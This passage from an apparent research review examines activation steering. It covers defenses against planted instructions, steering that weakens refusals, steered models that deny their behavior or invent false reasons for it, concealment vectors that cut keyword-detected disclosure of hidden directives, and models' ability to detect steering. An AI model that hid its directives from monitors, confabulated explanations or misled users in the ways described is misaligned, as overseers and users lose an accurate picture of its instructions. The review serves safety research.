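CounterSteer computes the difference in average activations between paired cases that differ in whether the model followed a planted instruction. This gives a direction that roughly represents "treat this as an instruction". As the model reads a tool's output, CounterSteer subtracts this direction from the activation at every token, then rescales the activation to its original length. It does not steer the user's message or the model's answer.

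On five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the planted instructions succeeded in 21% to 100% of cases without the defense and 0% to 17% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, though they lost more when they had to reason about the steered text. When an attacker adapted to the defense, it still reduced the attacker's success rate on the two most thoroughly tested models from about 70% to 18%. The defense was much less effective when the attacker tried only to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. The model seems to determine such details later, as it writes them.

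Russinovich's results are stronger evidence for steering than the tests with users, because he tried attacks designed with full knowledge of the vector. They also concern an easier question about whose instructions to follow. An assistant should almost never obey orders in a stranger's email, so steering can suppress all such orders at once. Russinovich leaves out the case where the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Obeying them may then be correct, and a vector that weakens all of them could interfere with the user's request.

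### Side effects on refusals

Resistance to users is valuable only if the model keeps its other safeguards. Braun and colleagues note that researchers have linked the refusal of harmful requests to a direction in the model's activations. A steering vector for an unrelated behavior could therefore accidentally weaken refusals if it points partly in the opposite direction.

A third coordinate in the toy model, for the tendency to refuse, can show this. If the examples of formal writing happened to contain fewer refusals than the casual ones, the difference of means might be (0, 1, −0.5). With a coefficient of 3, this vector adds 3 to the formal score and subtracts 1.5 from the refusal score. If refusing a harmful request scored 1 higher than complying before steering, the chance of a refusal would fall from 73% to 38%, without the user having to argue.

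Neither Wu and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested how their vectors affect the handling of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues did run MMLU, but a general knowledge test would not reveal a problem there. Russinovich checked for the opposite failure, in which a defense looks secure because the model has stopped acting at all, and rejected any steering strength that caused it. An operator would need to run both checks for each new vector and coefficient.

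Steering also bypasses the chain of command that providers teach their models. If an operator uses the system prompt to request something the provider forbids, a well-trained model can recognize the conflict and refuse. A steering vector gives the model no instruction to refuse and doesn't identify who applied it or what authority they have. The provider therefore has to decide, before the model runs, which vectors an operator may use.

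### When users should be able to correct the model

In the tests above, a model succeeds when it resists the user. That is clearly right for some rules. A pharmacy's assistant should not reveal another customer's prescriptions because someone insists. But one of the 20 behaviors Wu and colleagues tested was answering only in Spanish, and there the best score goes to a model that refuses to answer in Spanish when the user asks it to. Vectors were especially good at suppressing languages, emojis and exclamation marks.

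In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) also tested steering against users' requests. They steered three coding models toward one programming language or library while the user explicitly asked for another. The models often followed the vector instead of the user, especially when it favored a common choice such as Python or NumPy. Steering toward rarer choices was less effective, and stronger steering on a plotting-library task led to repetitive or incomplete code. An operator may have good reasons to prefer Python when the user hasn't specified a language, but a user who asks for C++ because the rest of their program is in C++ gets nothing useful from a model that writes Python.

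The jargon vector is a harder case. Ngo and Chattopadhyay intend it for people suspected of collecting a model's answers to train a competing one, and they want those people not to notice it. They assume the provider can identify such people, but they don't test a way of doing so. Any detector will sometimes flag an honest customer, perhaps a school that sends thousands of arithmetic problems. That customer would get unreadable explanations and could not fix them by asking for plain English. Steering can also introduce errors. With another of their styles at a stronger setting, the model rounded too early and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

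An operator's choice can be a rule or a default, and users should be able to override only the defaults. Privacy rules and safety limits should hold whatever the user writes. Tone, language, level of difficulty and choice of tools are usually defaults, meant for users who haven't expressed a preference. A system prompt can make this distinction with an instruction such as "be formal unless the user asks otherwise". A constant steering vector applies regardless of what the user asks, so strengthening it against abuse strengthens it equally against legitimate requests.

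Operators could work around this by including legitimate requests in the vector's training data, with answers that grant them, although vectors have so far handled conditional rules poorly. Putting the choice in ordinary software is more dependable. A menu for language or reading level could lower the steering coefficient or switch the vector off for that user, who would then not need to argue with the model.

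## What a steered model says about its own behavior

A user who finds an assistant oddly formal may ask it why. If the formality comes from a system prompt, the model can read the instruction and give the true reason. If it comes from a steering vector, the context contains no such instruction. In experiments, steered models don't quote instructions, but they still comment on their own behavior, and some of these comments are false. Supporters of steering expect models to stay silent about their instructions, and these results support that only in part.

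### How written instructions end up in answers

A model can quote a written instruction, reason about it, or cite it as the reason for an answer. Wu and colleagues give an example of this meta-commentary from Gemma-3-27B. The system prompt forbids capitals and is placed after the user's message. After 200 invented exchanges meant to wear down this rule, the user asks how to wrap a present, demands an answer in capital letters, and tells the model to ignore whatever comes next. The model first agrees to the system prompt ("I will maintain a lowercase format for my responses"), then copies the user's question and explains that "as instructed, I will not respond in all capital letters". The advice on wrapping is only a few sentences long and ends by referring the user to online videos.

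Wu and colleagues say such recitals are common when the system prompt follows the user's message, though they give no rate. This is probably partly because Gemma 3 has no separate system role, and "Okay, I understand" is a normal reply to a user who seems to have just made a request. A model that can tell the operator's text from the user's should do this less often.

An operator can forbid a model to mention its instructions, but the model may then mention the ban. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each system prompt contained a hidden directive and a ban on phrases such as "based on my instructions". A keyword search found references to the instructions in nearly every chain of thought from Kimi K2.6 and in about 80% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.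 In two Qwen models, most of the references were to the ban itself, such as a reminder not to use "any of the forbidden phrases". The search found references in only about 10% of GLM-5.1's chains of thought, so written instructions don't always lead to much commentary.

### What a steered model leaves out

In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user makes the same request for wrapping instructions in capital letters, but a steering vector suppresses the capitals. Gemma-3-12B writes a complete guide in ordinary letters, with no "as instructed" and no refusal. Someone who just wants to wrap a present would prefer this answer. But the model introduces it, in ordinary letters, as a guide "using all capital letters".

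The likely cause is that the user's request is still in the context, and models often restate a request before carrying it out. The vector made capital letters less likely but did not change the request, so the model restated it and then failed to follow it. Such contradictions may be a general side effect of steering. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more contradiction and ambiguity in steered answers than in unsteered ones across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

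The user could at least learn from the prompted model's clumsy answer that a rule against capitals existed. The steered model's answer looks like a malfunction, and the user cannot tell that somebody chose this behavior.

### Interruptions

Steered models sometimes break off an answer that has gone wrong and start again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models toward concepts unrelated to the question. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into features, many of which match a recognizable concept. They asked 38 "explain how" questions and added a single irrelevant feature at every token of each answer. For each feature, they set the strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. Another language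 model then split each answer at any explicit restart and scored the parts.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started over. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

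Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts improved the answer, which gives the paper's headline rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials.

The researchers also looked inside the model for the cause and found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers randomly paired with other questions. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features of similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so as a group they don't seem to simply detect when an answer is off topic.

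These interruptions probably do not mean that the model has detected the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart, and active steering seems to have made restarts less likely.

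"I made a mistake" is accurate about the answer but misleading about the cause, which was a vector that somebody else had added. The restart also seems to help the model return to the topic. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 on a separate relevance scale when the model had no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when it continued from a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. The wording of the correction might guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text does, or the act of correcting might engage other parts of the network. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

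Steering toward a tone would probably cause fewer restarts than steering toward an irrelevant concept, because a change of tone doesn't take an answer off topic. This is a guess, since McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant concepts. They also found that telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and they suggest that prompts could also suppress restarts.

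### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steered model, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, commented on itself constantly. Anthropic had turned up the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, states that it used neither a system prompt nor fine-tuning. The model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll, and it was likely to describe the bridge when users asked what it imagined it looked like.

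riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, preserves a conversation that the model opened with "Welcome to the Golden Gate Bridge". Asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it denied having any fixation. Asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge", and wrongly stated that its first message hadn't named it. It then gave a reason for bringing up the bridge later: "I decided to be whimsical and pretend I was in San Francisco". The user proposed a game in which it had to avoid the subject, and it lost every round. In the end it wrote that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge.

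That last remark is close to the truth, but it came right after the user had pointed out another slip, and the model had been agreeing with the user throughout, even while denying the facts. Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024) describes moments when the model seemed to be "realizing" that something was wrong. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, reports a similar case from the research behind the demonstration: with a feature for slurs turned up, Claude alternated between using slurs and saying how horrible it was to use them. A later experiment by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that the model may have been reacting in all of these cases to what it had just written. The cases are also anecdotes about one old model under much heavier steering than a commercial product would use.

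### Omission, denial and invention

The bridge conversation contains a denial and an invented reason, and both differ from not mentioning a cause. An assistant that writes formally without explaining why only leaves something out, but one that says "nobody has set my tone" when someone has tells the user something false. If a system prompt set the tone, an auditor can catch the false denial by reading the log. If a steering vector set it, the log contains no instruction about tone, so the denial appears to be true. The model may not be lying in that case, because its statement is consistent with everything it can read.

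An invented reason can do more harm, because the user may act on it. Suppose the assistant says it is only matching the formality of the user's messages. The user might write more casually, still get stiff replies, and conclude that their own writing is the problem.

### Explaining a request that the user never made

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, managed to produce invented reasons in a controlled experiment. Confabulation is a psychologists' term for a false explanation that a person gives without meaning to deceive. The procedure, with a cellphone as the real topic and a quark as the injected one, was as follows:

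1. Run the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and average the residual stream over the last few tokens of the prompt, at each of a range of layers. Call this average ψ.
2. Remove the part of ψ that lies along directions shared across prompts, leaving the vector v. If ψ = (5, 2) and the first coordinate is the shared part, then v = (0, 2).
3. Give the model "Write a haiku about a cellphone" and add v at the same layers to the last few tokens of the prompt.
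4. Let the model reason and answer with no further changes.

Ordinary steering adds a vector at every new token, whereas this method changes only a few positions in the prompt. The effect lasts because the model keeps attending to those positions as it writes.

Ou tested eight pairs of topics on six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to quote the user's request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Of the 96 haikus written by the four models whose poems were easy to score, 95 were about the injected topic. In their chains of thought, the models discussed quarks competently and never mentioned cellphones.

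Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table shows what the haikus were about, with 96 attempts per row.

| Warning in the prompt | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| States the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Asks the model to re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Says that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

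When Ou steered the model off topic through its activations, even a warning that stated the correct topic almost never brought it back to that topic. The same kind of warning did correct the model when Ou instead wrote the off-topic request into the prompt as ordinary text.

The warnings also prompted invented explanations. In one chain of thought, R1-Qwen-7B reasoned that the user had first wanted a quark haiku, "but then corrected themselves", and now wanted one about antibiotics. The user had never mentioned antibiotics. After a warning, 29% of that model's chains of thought included invented stories like this about the user. In the rest, the model kept to the injected topic without inventing a story.

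Ou interprets these stories as the model defending a false belief. He points out that they became more common as the warnings became more direct, rising from 8% after the vague warning to 33% after the request to re-read and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. A simpler explanation is the wording of the warnings. The most direct one was "Wait, something is off: the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone", which suggests a mix-up involving the user. If the model's internal state represents a request for one topic and the text names another, it is sensible to guess that the user changed their mind. The story is still false, but the model may have reached it by ordinary inference from a corrupted input.

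Other instructions could also be injected, such as "write in French only", which made R1-Qwen-7B answer a plain English request in French. When warned in English that something was off, it treated the warning as French and carried on. When asked "Are you sure that's what I asked?" in the next message, it insisted that the request was real. A specific correction restored English, although the model treated this in its reasoning as the user changing their mind. These results come from one representative answer per case, but they suggest that a user who knows exactly what is wrong can sometimes fix the output without learning the cause.

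Ou also found that, on R1-Qwen-7B, the injection made the model attend to the true topic two to three times as much as in a normal run. Blocking that attention did not change the steered answer, but in a normal run it made the model lose the topic entirely. A model can therefore attend strongly to an instruction that has no influence on its answer, which is another reason to be cautious about explaining prompt leaks by attention drift.

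These findings don't carry over directly to the steering vectors that operators would use. Ou tried adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector throughout the answer, but this did not reproduce the effect. Weak steering left the haiku on the true topic, and steering strong enough to change the topic mostly produced repetitive text. A non-reasoning model showed the effect only weakly. In other experiments, models do notice an injected concept, which Ou attributes to the concept being added to an intact request instead of overwriting it. The haiku experiment shows that a change in activations can lead a model to give a false account of its instructions, but nobody has measured how often a vector for tone or persona does this.

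### Removing the words but not the evidence

Steering can also control whether a model mentions instructions in its prompt. Shi and colleagues compared activations under system prompts that contained a directive, with and without an order to conceal it, and used the average difference as a steering vector. The vectors for concealing harmless and harmful directives were very similar, so the researchers averaged them.

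They generated 480 outputs with MiniMax-M2.5 at three steering strengths. They measured disclosure with the keyword search for phrases such as "my system prompt" and with a monitor, a second language model that read only the chain of thought and judged from its meaning whether something was influencing it. Steering toward concealment cut keyword disclosure from 43.8% to 21.9%. The share of outputs the monitor flagged changed by only 0.6 percentage points, and MiniMax-M2.5 followed its directives about as often as before.

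Measurements of the activations in three models help explain this. The concealment order moved the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that separated harmless directives from harmful ones. Movement along one direction therefore barely changes the position along the other, so the order could change what the model said about the directive without weakening the directive itself.

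The effect on keywords was much smaller in Qwen3-14B, where disclosure fell only from 7.5% to 6.5%, although a random vector of the same size raised it to 12.5%. The monitor's scores were also close to the maximum in that model, at 93% to 98%, so small differences would be hard to detect. A large loss of evidence would still have been visible, but the monitor detected none in either model.

Most users have less evidence than the monitor, because they may see only the final answer. In a separate test without steering, a language model could work out the specific directive from 80.6% of the chains of thought but only 58.2% of the matching final answers. Steering in the opposite direction made MiniMax-M2.5 recite instructions that its prompt had told it to conceal, so anyone who controls the activations may also be able to use a vector to expose a written prompt.

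### When silence helps the user

Most players want a game character to stay silent about its instructions, and a recipe assistant doesn't need to explain in every answer that it discusses only cooking. In these cases steering has an advantage over a prompt that the model keeps repeating, though a model such as GLM-5.1 might do nearly as well if the prompt told it not to mention its instructions. But when a user sincerely asks why the assistant behaves as it does, a steered model has to guess, whereas a prompted model can give the true reason if the operator permits it.

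An operator could give the steered model something true to cite by adding a sentence to the system prompt, such as "this assistant is set to a formal tone". That sentence might leak, but it would reveal little that users couldn't already see. The model might not use it, since Ou's models ignored a plain statement of what the user had asked for. A notice in the interface doesn't depend on the model. Every Golden Gate Claude reply came with a notice that the model was experimental and that users should not expect reasonable responses, and this notice remained accurate even when the model denied having mentioned the bridge.

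## Whether a model can tell that it is being steered

A steered model can sometimes tell that something is wrong by reading its own answer. Detecting the steering vector is harder, because the evidence is only in the activations. A few models occasionally do this without training, and fine-tuning can make small models good at it. But most models answer "no" when asked if they are being steered, even when they are.

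### Concept injection

The standard test is concept injection, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed at Anthropic and ran on nine of the company's Claude models. It works as follows:

1. Make a vector for a concept such as bread by difference of means, comparing the request "Tell me about bread" with the same request about other words.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in some trials.
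3. Ask "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about.
4. Add the bread vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer. In control trials, add nothing.

A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model steered toward bread will soon write about bread, and could then infer the interference from its own text. A model that reports an injection in its first few words has no such text yet, so the information must come from its activations.

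The form of the question matters too. The bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model might say it is thinking about bread without having noticed anything. There is no obvious reason the vector would also make "yes" more likely, so a "yes" when the model is asked whether it notices steering would be better evidence.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

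Models usually failed to detect weak vectors, while strong ones dominated the answer or garbled it. In one trial, a vector for the ocean clearly influenced the answer in which the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Without first explaining the experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which is closer to how an ordinary user would ask. The model answered yes 20% of the time when no concept was injected and 42% of the time when one was. Only 2 of the 50 answers given under injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

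### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't change Claude's activations, so they have repeated the test on open models. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) found the same 20% in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But steering may just make small models more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2026) found that injections raised small models' preference for "yes" almost exactly as much on a control question as on the question about injected thoughts.

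The evidence from large models is stronger. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

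At many layers, however, an injected Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received the injection as that it had. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it answered "yes" to an absurd question about injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so agreeableness doesn't fully explain its reports, but the raw rates probably overstate how often it detected an injection.

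In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. They switched the vector off before asking the model whether it detected an injection, so it could detect one only through the keys and values it had stored for those earlier tokens. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

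The signal was much clearer inside the network. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. After an injection, a signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% near layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. When the model answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

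Prompting can bring some of this signal into the answer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. But the document's explanation may not have caused the improvement. With a vaguer question, the model was most accurate (84%) when the document was meaningless filler. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

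General uncertainty could also explain part of the effect. Injections shifted the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection did.

### Why "no" is the default

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based mainly on Gemma-3-27B. In the layers soon after the injection, some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress "gate" features in later layers, which normally promote the answer "no". The model reports an injection only when the disturbance suppresses the gates enough.

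Models don't have this circuit after pretraining alone. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers compared training stages of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to find out when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it still gave many false alarms. Direct preference optimization, the method from which SysVec takes its loss, cut false alarms to about zero, and the model still detected a moderate number of real injections. Training on preference data about any single subject produced some ability to detect injections.

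Later training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. These models could already detect far more injections than they reported.

### Training a model to notice

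In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to detect steering, using vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The models learned to name the injected concept, even when the prompt suggested a different one, and to report nothing if the input was clean or the vector was random noise. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' other abilities.

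The table shows how often the models detected and named 121 concepts that were not in the training data. For the five models also tested for resistance, it shows how often steering produced a particular wrong answer to a factual question.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Concept named after | Steered to wrong answer before | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
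| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

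None of the trained models gave a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test. In a separate test that varied the position of the injected token, Gemma gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials, so the true rate may not be quite zero. The new concepts included some close to a style of writing, such as legal language and chess notation. Gemma detected 93.8% of vectors in that group at a strength of 4.

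Gemma's ability to detect a vector depended heavily on the vector's direction. The researchers made vectors of equal length by ten other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the kind used in training (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the vectors from methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, 1% to 9% of those from methods below 0.3, and no random vectors.

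Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to recognize certain directions, not anomalies in general. Training encouraged this by rewarding the models for ignoring random vectors. Operators could therefore easily avoid detection by steering in a direction the models don't recognize. A vector found by direct optimization, such as SysVec's, might point far enough from the usual difference-of-means direction to escape notice, but the researchers didn't test such vectors.

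### How strong a vector must be

Activations vary from prompt to prompt even without steering, and a vector stands out only if it moves them well beyond this normal variation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa assume that the variation follows a normal distribution and derive a signal-to-noise ratio for the best possible detector:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the formula becomes

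SNR = α √(v₁²/σ₁² + v₂²/σ₂² + …)

In the toy model, v = (0, 1) affects only the formal score. If that score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the ratio is α. If the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is α/2, so the same vector is harder to detect.

The detector catches a share 1 − Φ(z − SNR) of steered cases, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z sets the false alarm rate. For a 1% false alarm rate, z is 2.33. If the standard deviation is 1, the detector then catches 9% of steered cases at α = 1, 37% at α = 2, 75% at α = 3 and 95% at α = 4.

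The trained Gemma model had an even sharper threshold. It detected no vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1, and 94% at 2. If we fit the formula to the last two figures, it predicts 29% detection at 0.5 and about 10% false alarms, both too high. The formula explains why detection rises quickly with strength but doesn't predict the actual rates.

It also describes an ideal detector, but a model may not use all the information in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a strong vector to one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. Early in pretraining, the model answered at chance (11.1%), while a linear classifier reading its activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

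Even on a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, which is above chance. Injecting a vector leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that learns to report it doesn't necessarily have wider access to its own computation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three much smaller models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, could also report where an injection was with better-than-chance accuracy.

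### Noticing without resisting

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering, and the models became easier to steer, although one might expect a model that notices steering to correct for it. Across 150 factual questions and six steering strengths, vectors for a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training than before.

The original models' lower scores partly reflect a breakdown in their answers rather than resistance to steering. Strong steering often garbled those answers, including 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's at the highest strength, and a garbled answer doesn't count as the intended wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

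The training also weakened safeguards and other abilities. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the strongest vector for compliance, it complied with 19% before and 55% after. Gemma's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling its weight changes down by a tenth raised this to only 33.2%, though detection stayed high. Operators are unlikely to deploy a model this damaged just so that it can report steering.

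Detection doesn't help the trained Gemma model resist steering because the layers after the injection gradually turn the effects of different vectors toward a shared direction that leads to a report. The average cosine similarity to this direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. Adding the turned vector directly at the last layer gave a report probability of 0.503, almost the same as with normal steering (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326.

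Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate for reporting an injection. Steering adds (0, 3, 0), and the later layers turn this into (0, 3, 2). The model is more likely to report the injection, but the formal score is still 3 higher. To resist the steering, the model would have to subtract that 3, which the training never rewarded.

### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may detect an injected vector without knowing which concept it represents. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times. Of those guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced guesses related to it.

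The researchers conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess. They attribute the correct guesses to ordinary steering, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely while the model writes its answer. When they stopped steering before the model began its answer, correct guesses became much rarer. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critique of Lindsey's experiment, makes the same objection.

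Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because they switched the vector off before asking the model. With a list of nine concepts and the best prompt, the model's late layers identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier steering may have left a concept more probable without the model recognizing that it had been injected.

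A model that can tell users it is being steered, but not how, would still help a user who wants to know whether someone is steering the assistant. The user wouldn't learn, though, whether the steering vector sets a formal tone or favors a sponsor's products.

### Whether this is introspection

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection even in people, and that some consider it an illusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a model introspects only if it has an internal representation that is about another of its internal states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length might detect steering reliably, but it wouldn't meet this definition.

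Singh and colleagues tested for a simpler problem with Lindsey's experiment. Every steered trial in it is also unusual, so a model could pass by noticing only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but included a user message telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these messages as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between interference with the text, interference with the activations, and neither, Llama still tended to choose the activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither.

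The researchers conclude that these tests don't show that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out. Lindsey also acknowledges having no direct evidence of such representations. The gate circuit in Gemma shows that detection involves more than a tendency to say "yes", but a circuit that responds to any irregularity would also fit Singh and colleagues' results.

A simple alarm would be enough to tell users about steering, whether or not it counts as introspection. Confusion between text and activations is a bigger practical problem, because a model that can't tell them apart might attribute something the user wrote to a hidden vector, or treat a real vector as a strange request.

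### What a denial is worth

How a model's developers trained it affects both whether it can notice steering and how much evidence its denial provides. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant is being steered, and asks whether it is experiencing anything unusual. If it behaves like Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's test, it will fail to say yes in 58% of steered cases and 80% of unsteered ones. A denial therefore lowers the probability of steering only from 50% to 0.58/(0.58 + 0.80), or 42%. A "yes" raises it to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.20), or 68%.

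A denial from the best model in *Steering Awareness* would be much stronger evidence that it isn't being steered. That model misses 4.5% of vectors like those in its training, so with no false alarms, its denial would lower the probability of steering from 50% to about 4%. But the model would miss nearly all vectors that point in a very different direction from those in its training. If the operator used one of those, a denial would leave the probability close to 50%.

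Concept vectors may also be easier to notice than the states an operator would want to induce. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes tests in which injected states of pain changed models' behavior and remained readable in their activations. After training, a model could name such a state without error. Without that training, the injected states produced no more reports than matched controls did, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

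Results for the newest models are scarce. In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on December 4, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that outsiders can't directly test the closed models most likely to have the ability. The best-known figure comes from Opus 4 and 4.1, which are several generations behind the current Claude models.

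The provider has a lot of control over whether the model reports being steered. A bias vector made Gemma much more likely to report injections, and a provider could presumably add a steering vector with the opposite effect or train the model to deny all steering. Users who asked would then get the same "no" that most models already give.

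## Undisclosed steering as hidden influence on users

If users can't tell whether someone is steering an assistant, they also can't tell on whose behalf it answers. Hidden influence is control that changes what an assistant tells people or leads them to believe, without their knowledge. Some experiments have shown that steering can change the positions a model takes, and others that slanted models can change people's opinions and purchases. The experiments on people slanted their models mainly with hidden written instructions, so they don't show that a steering vector can change people's opinions. But users respond to the text they read, so a vector that produced the same text should have the same effect.

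### Who could apply a vector and what the user would see

Any provider, or any operator with access to a model's internals, could apply a steering vector to make the assistant favor a hotel chain or a political party, flatter its users, or sound warm enough that lonely people keep talking to it.

The user would see an ordinary answer. Someone who asked for hotel recommendations would get a list with sensible reasons for each choice, and would never see the list that the unsteered model would have written.

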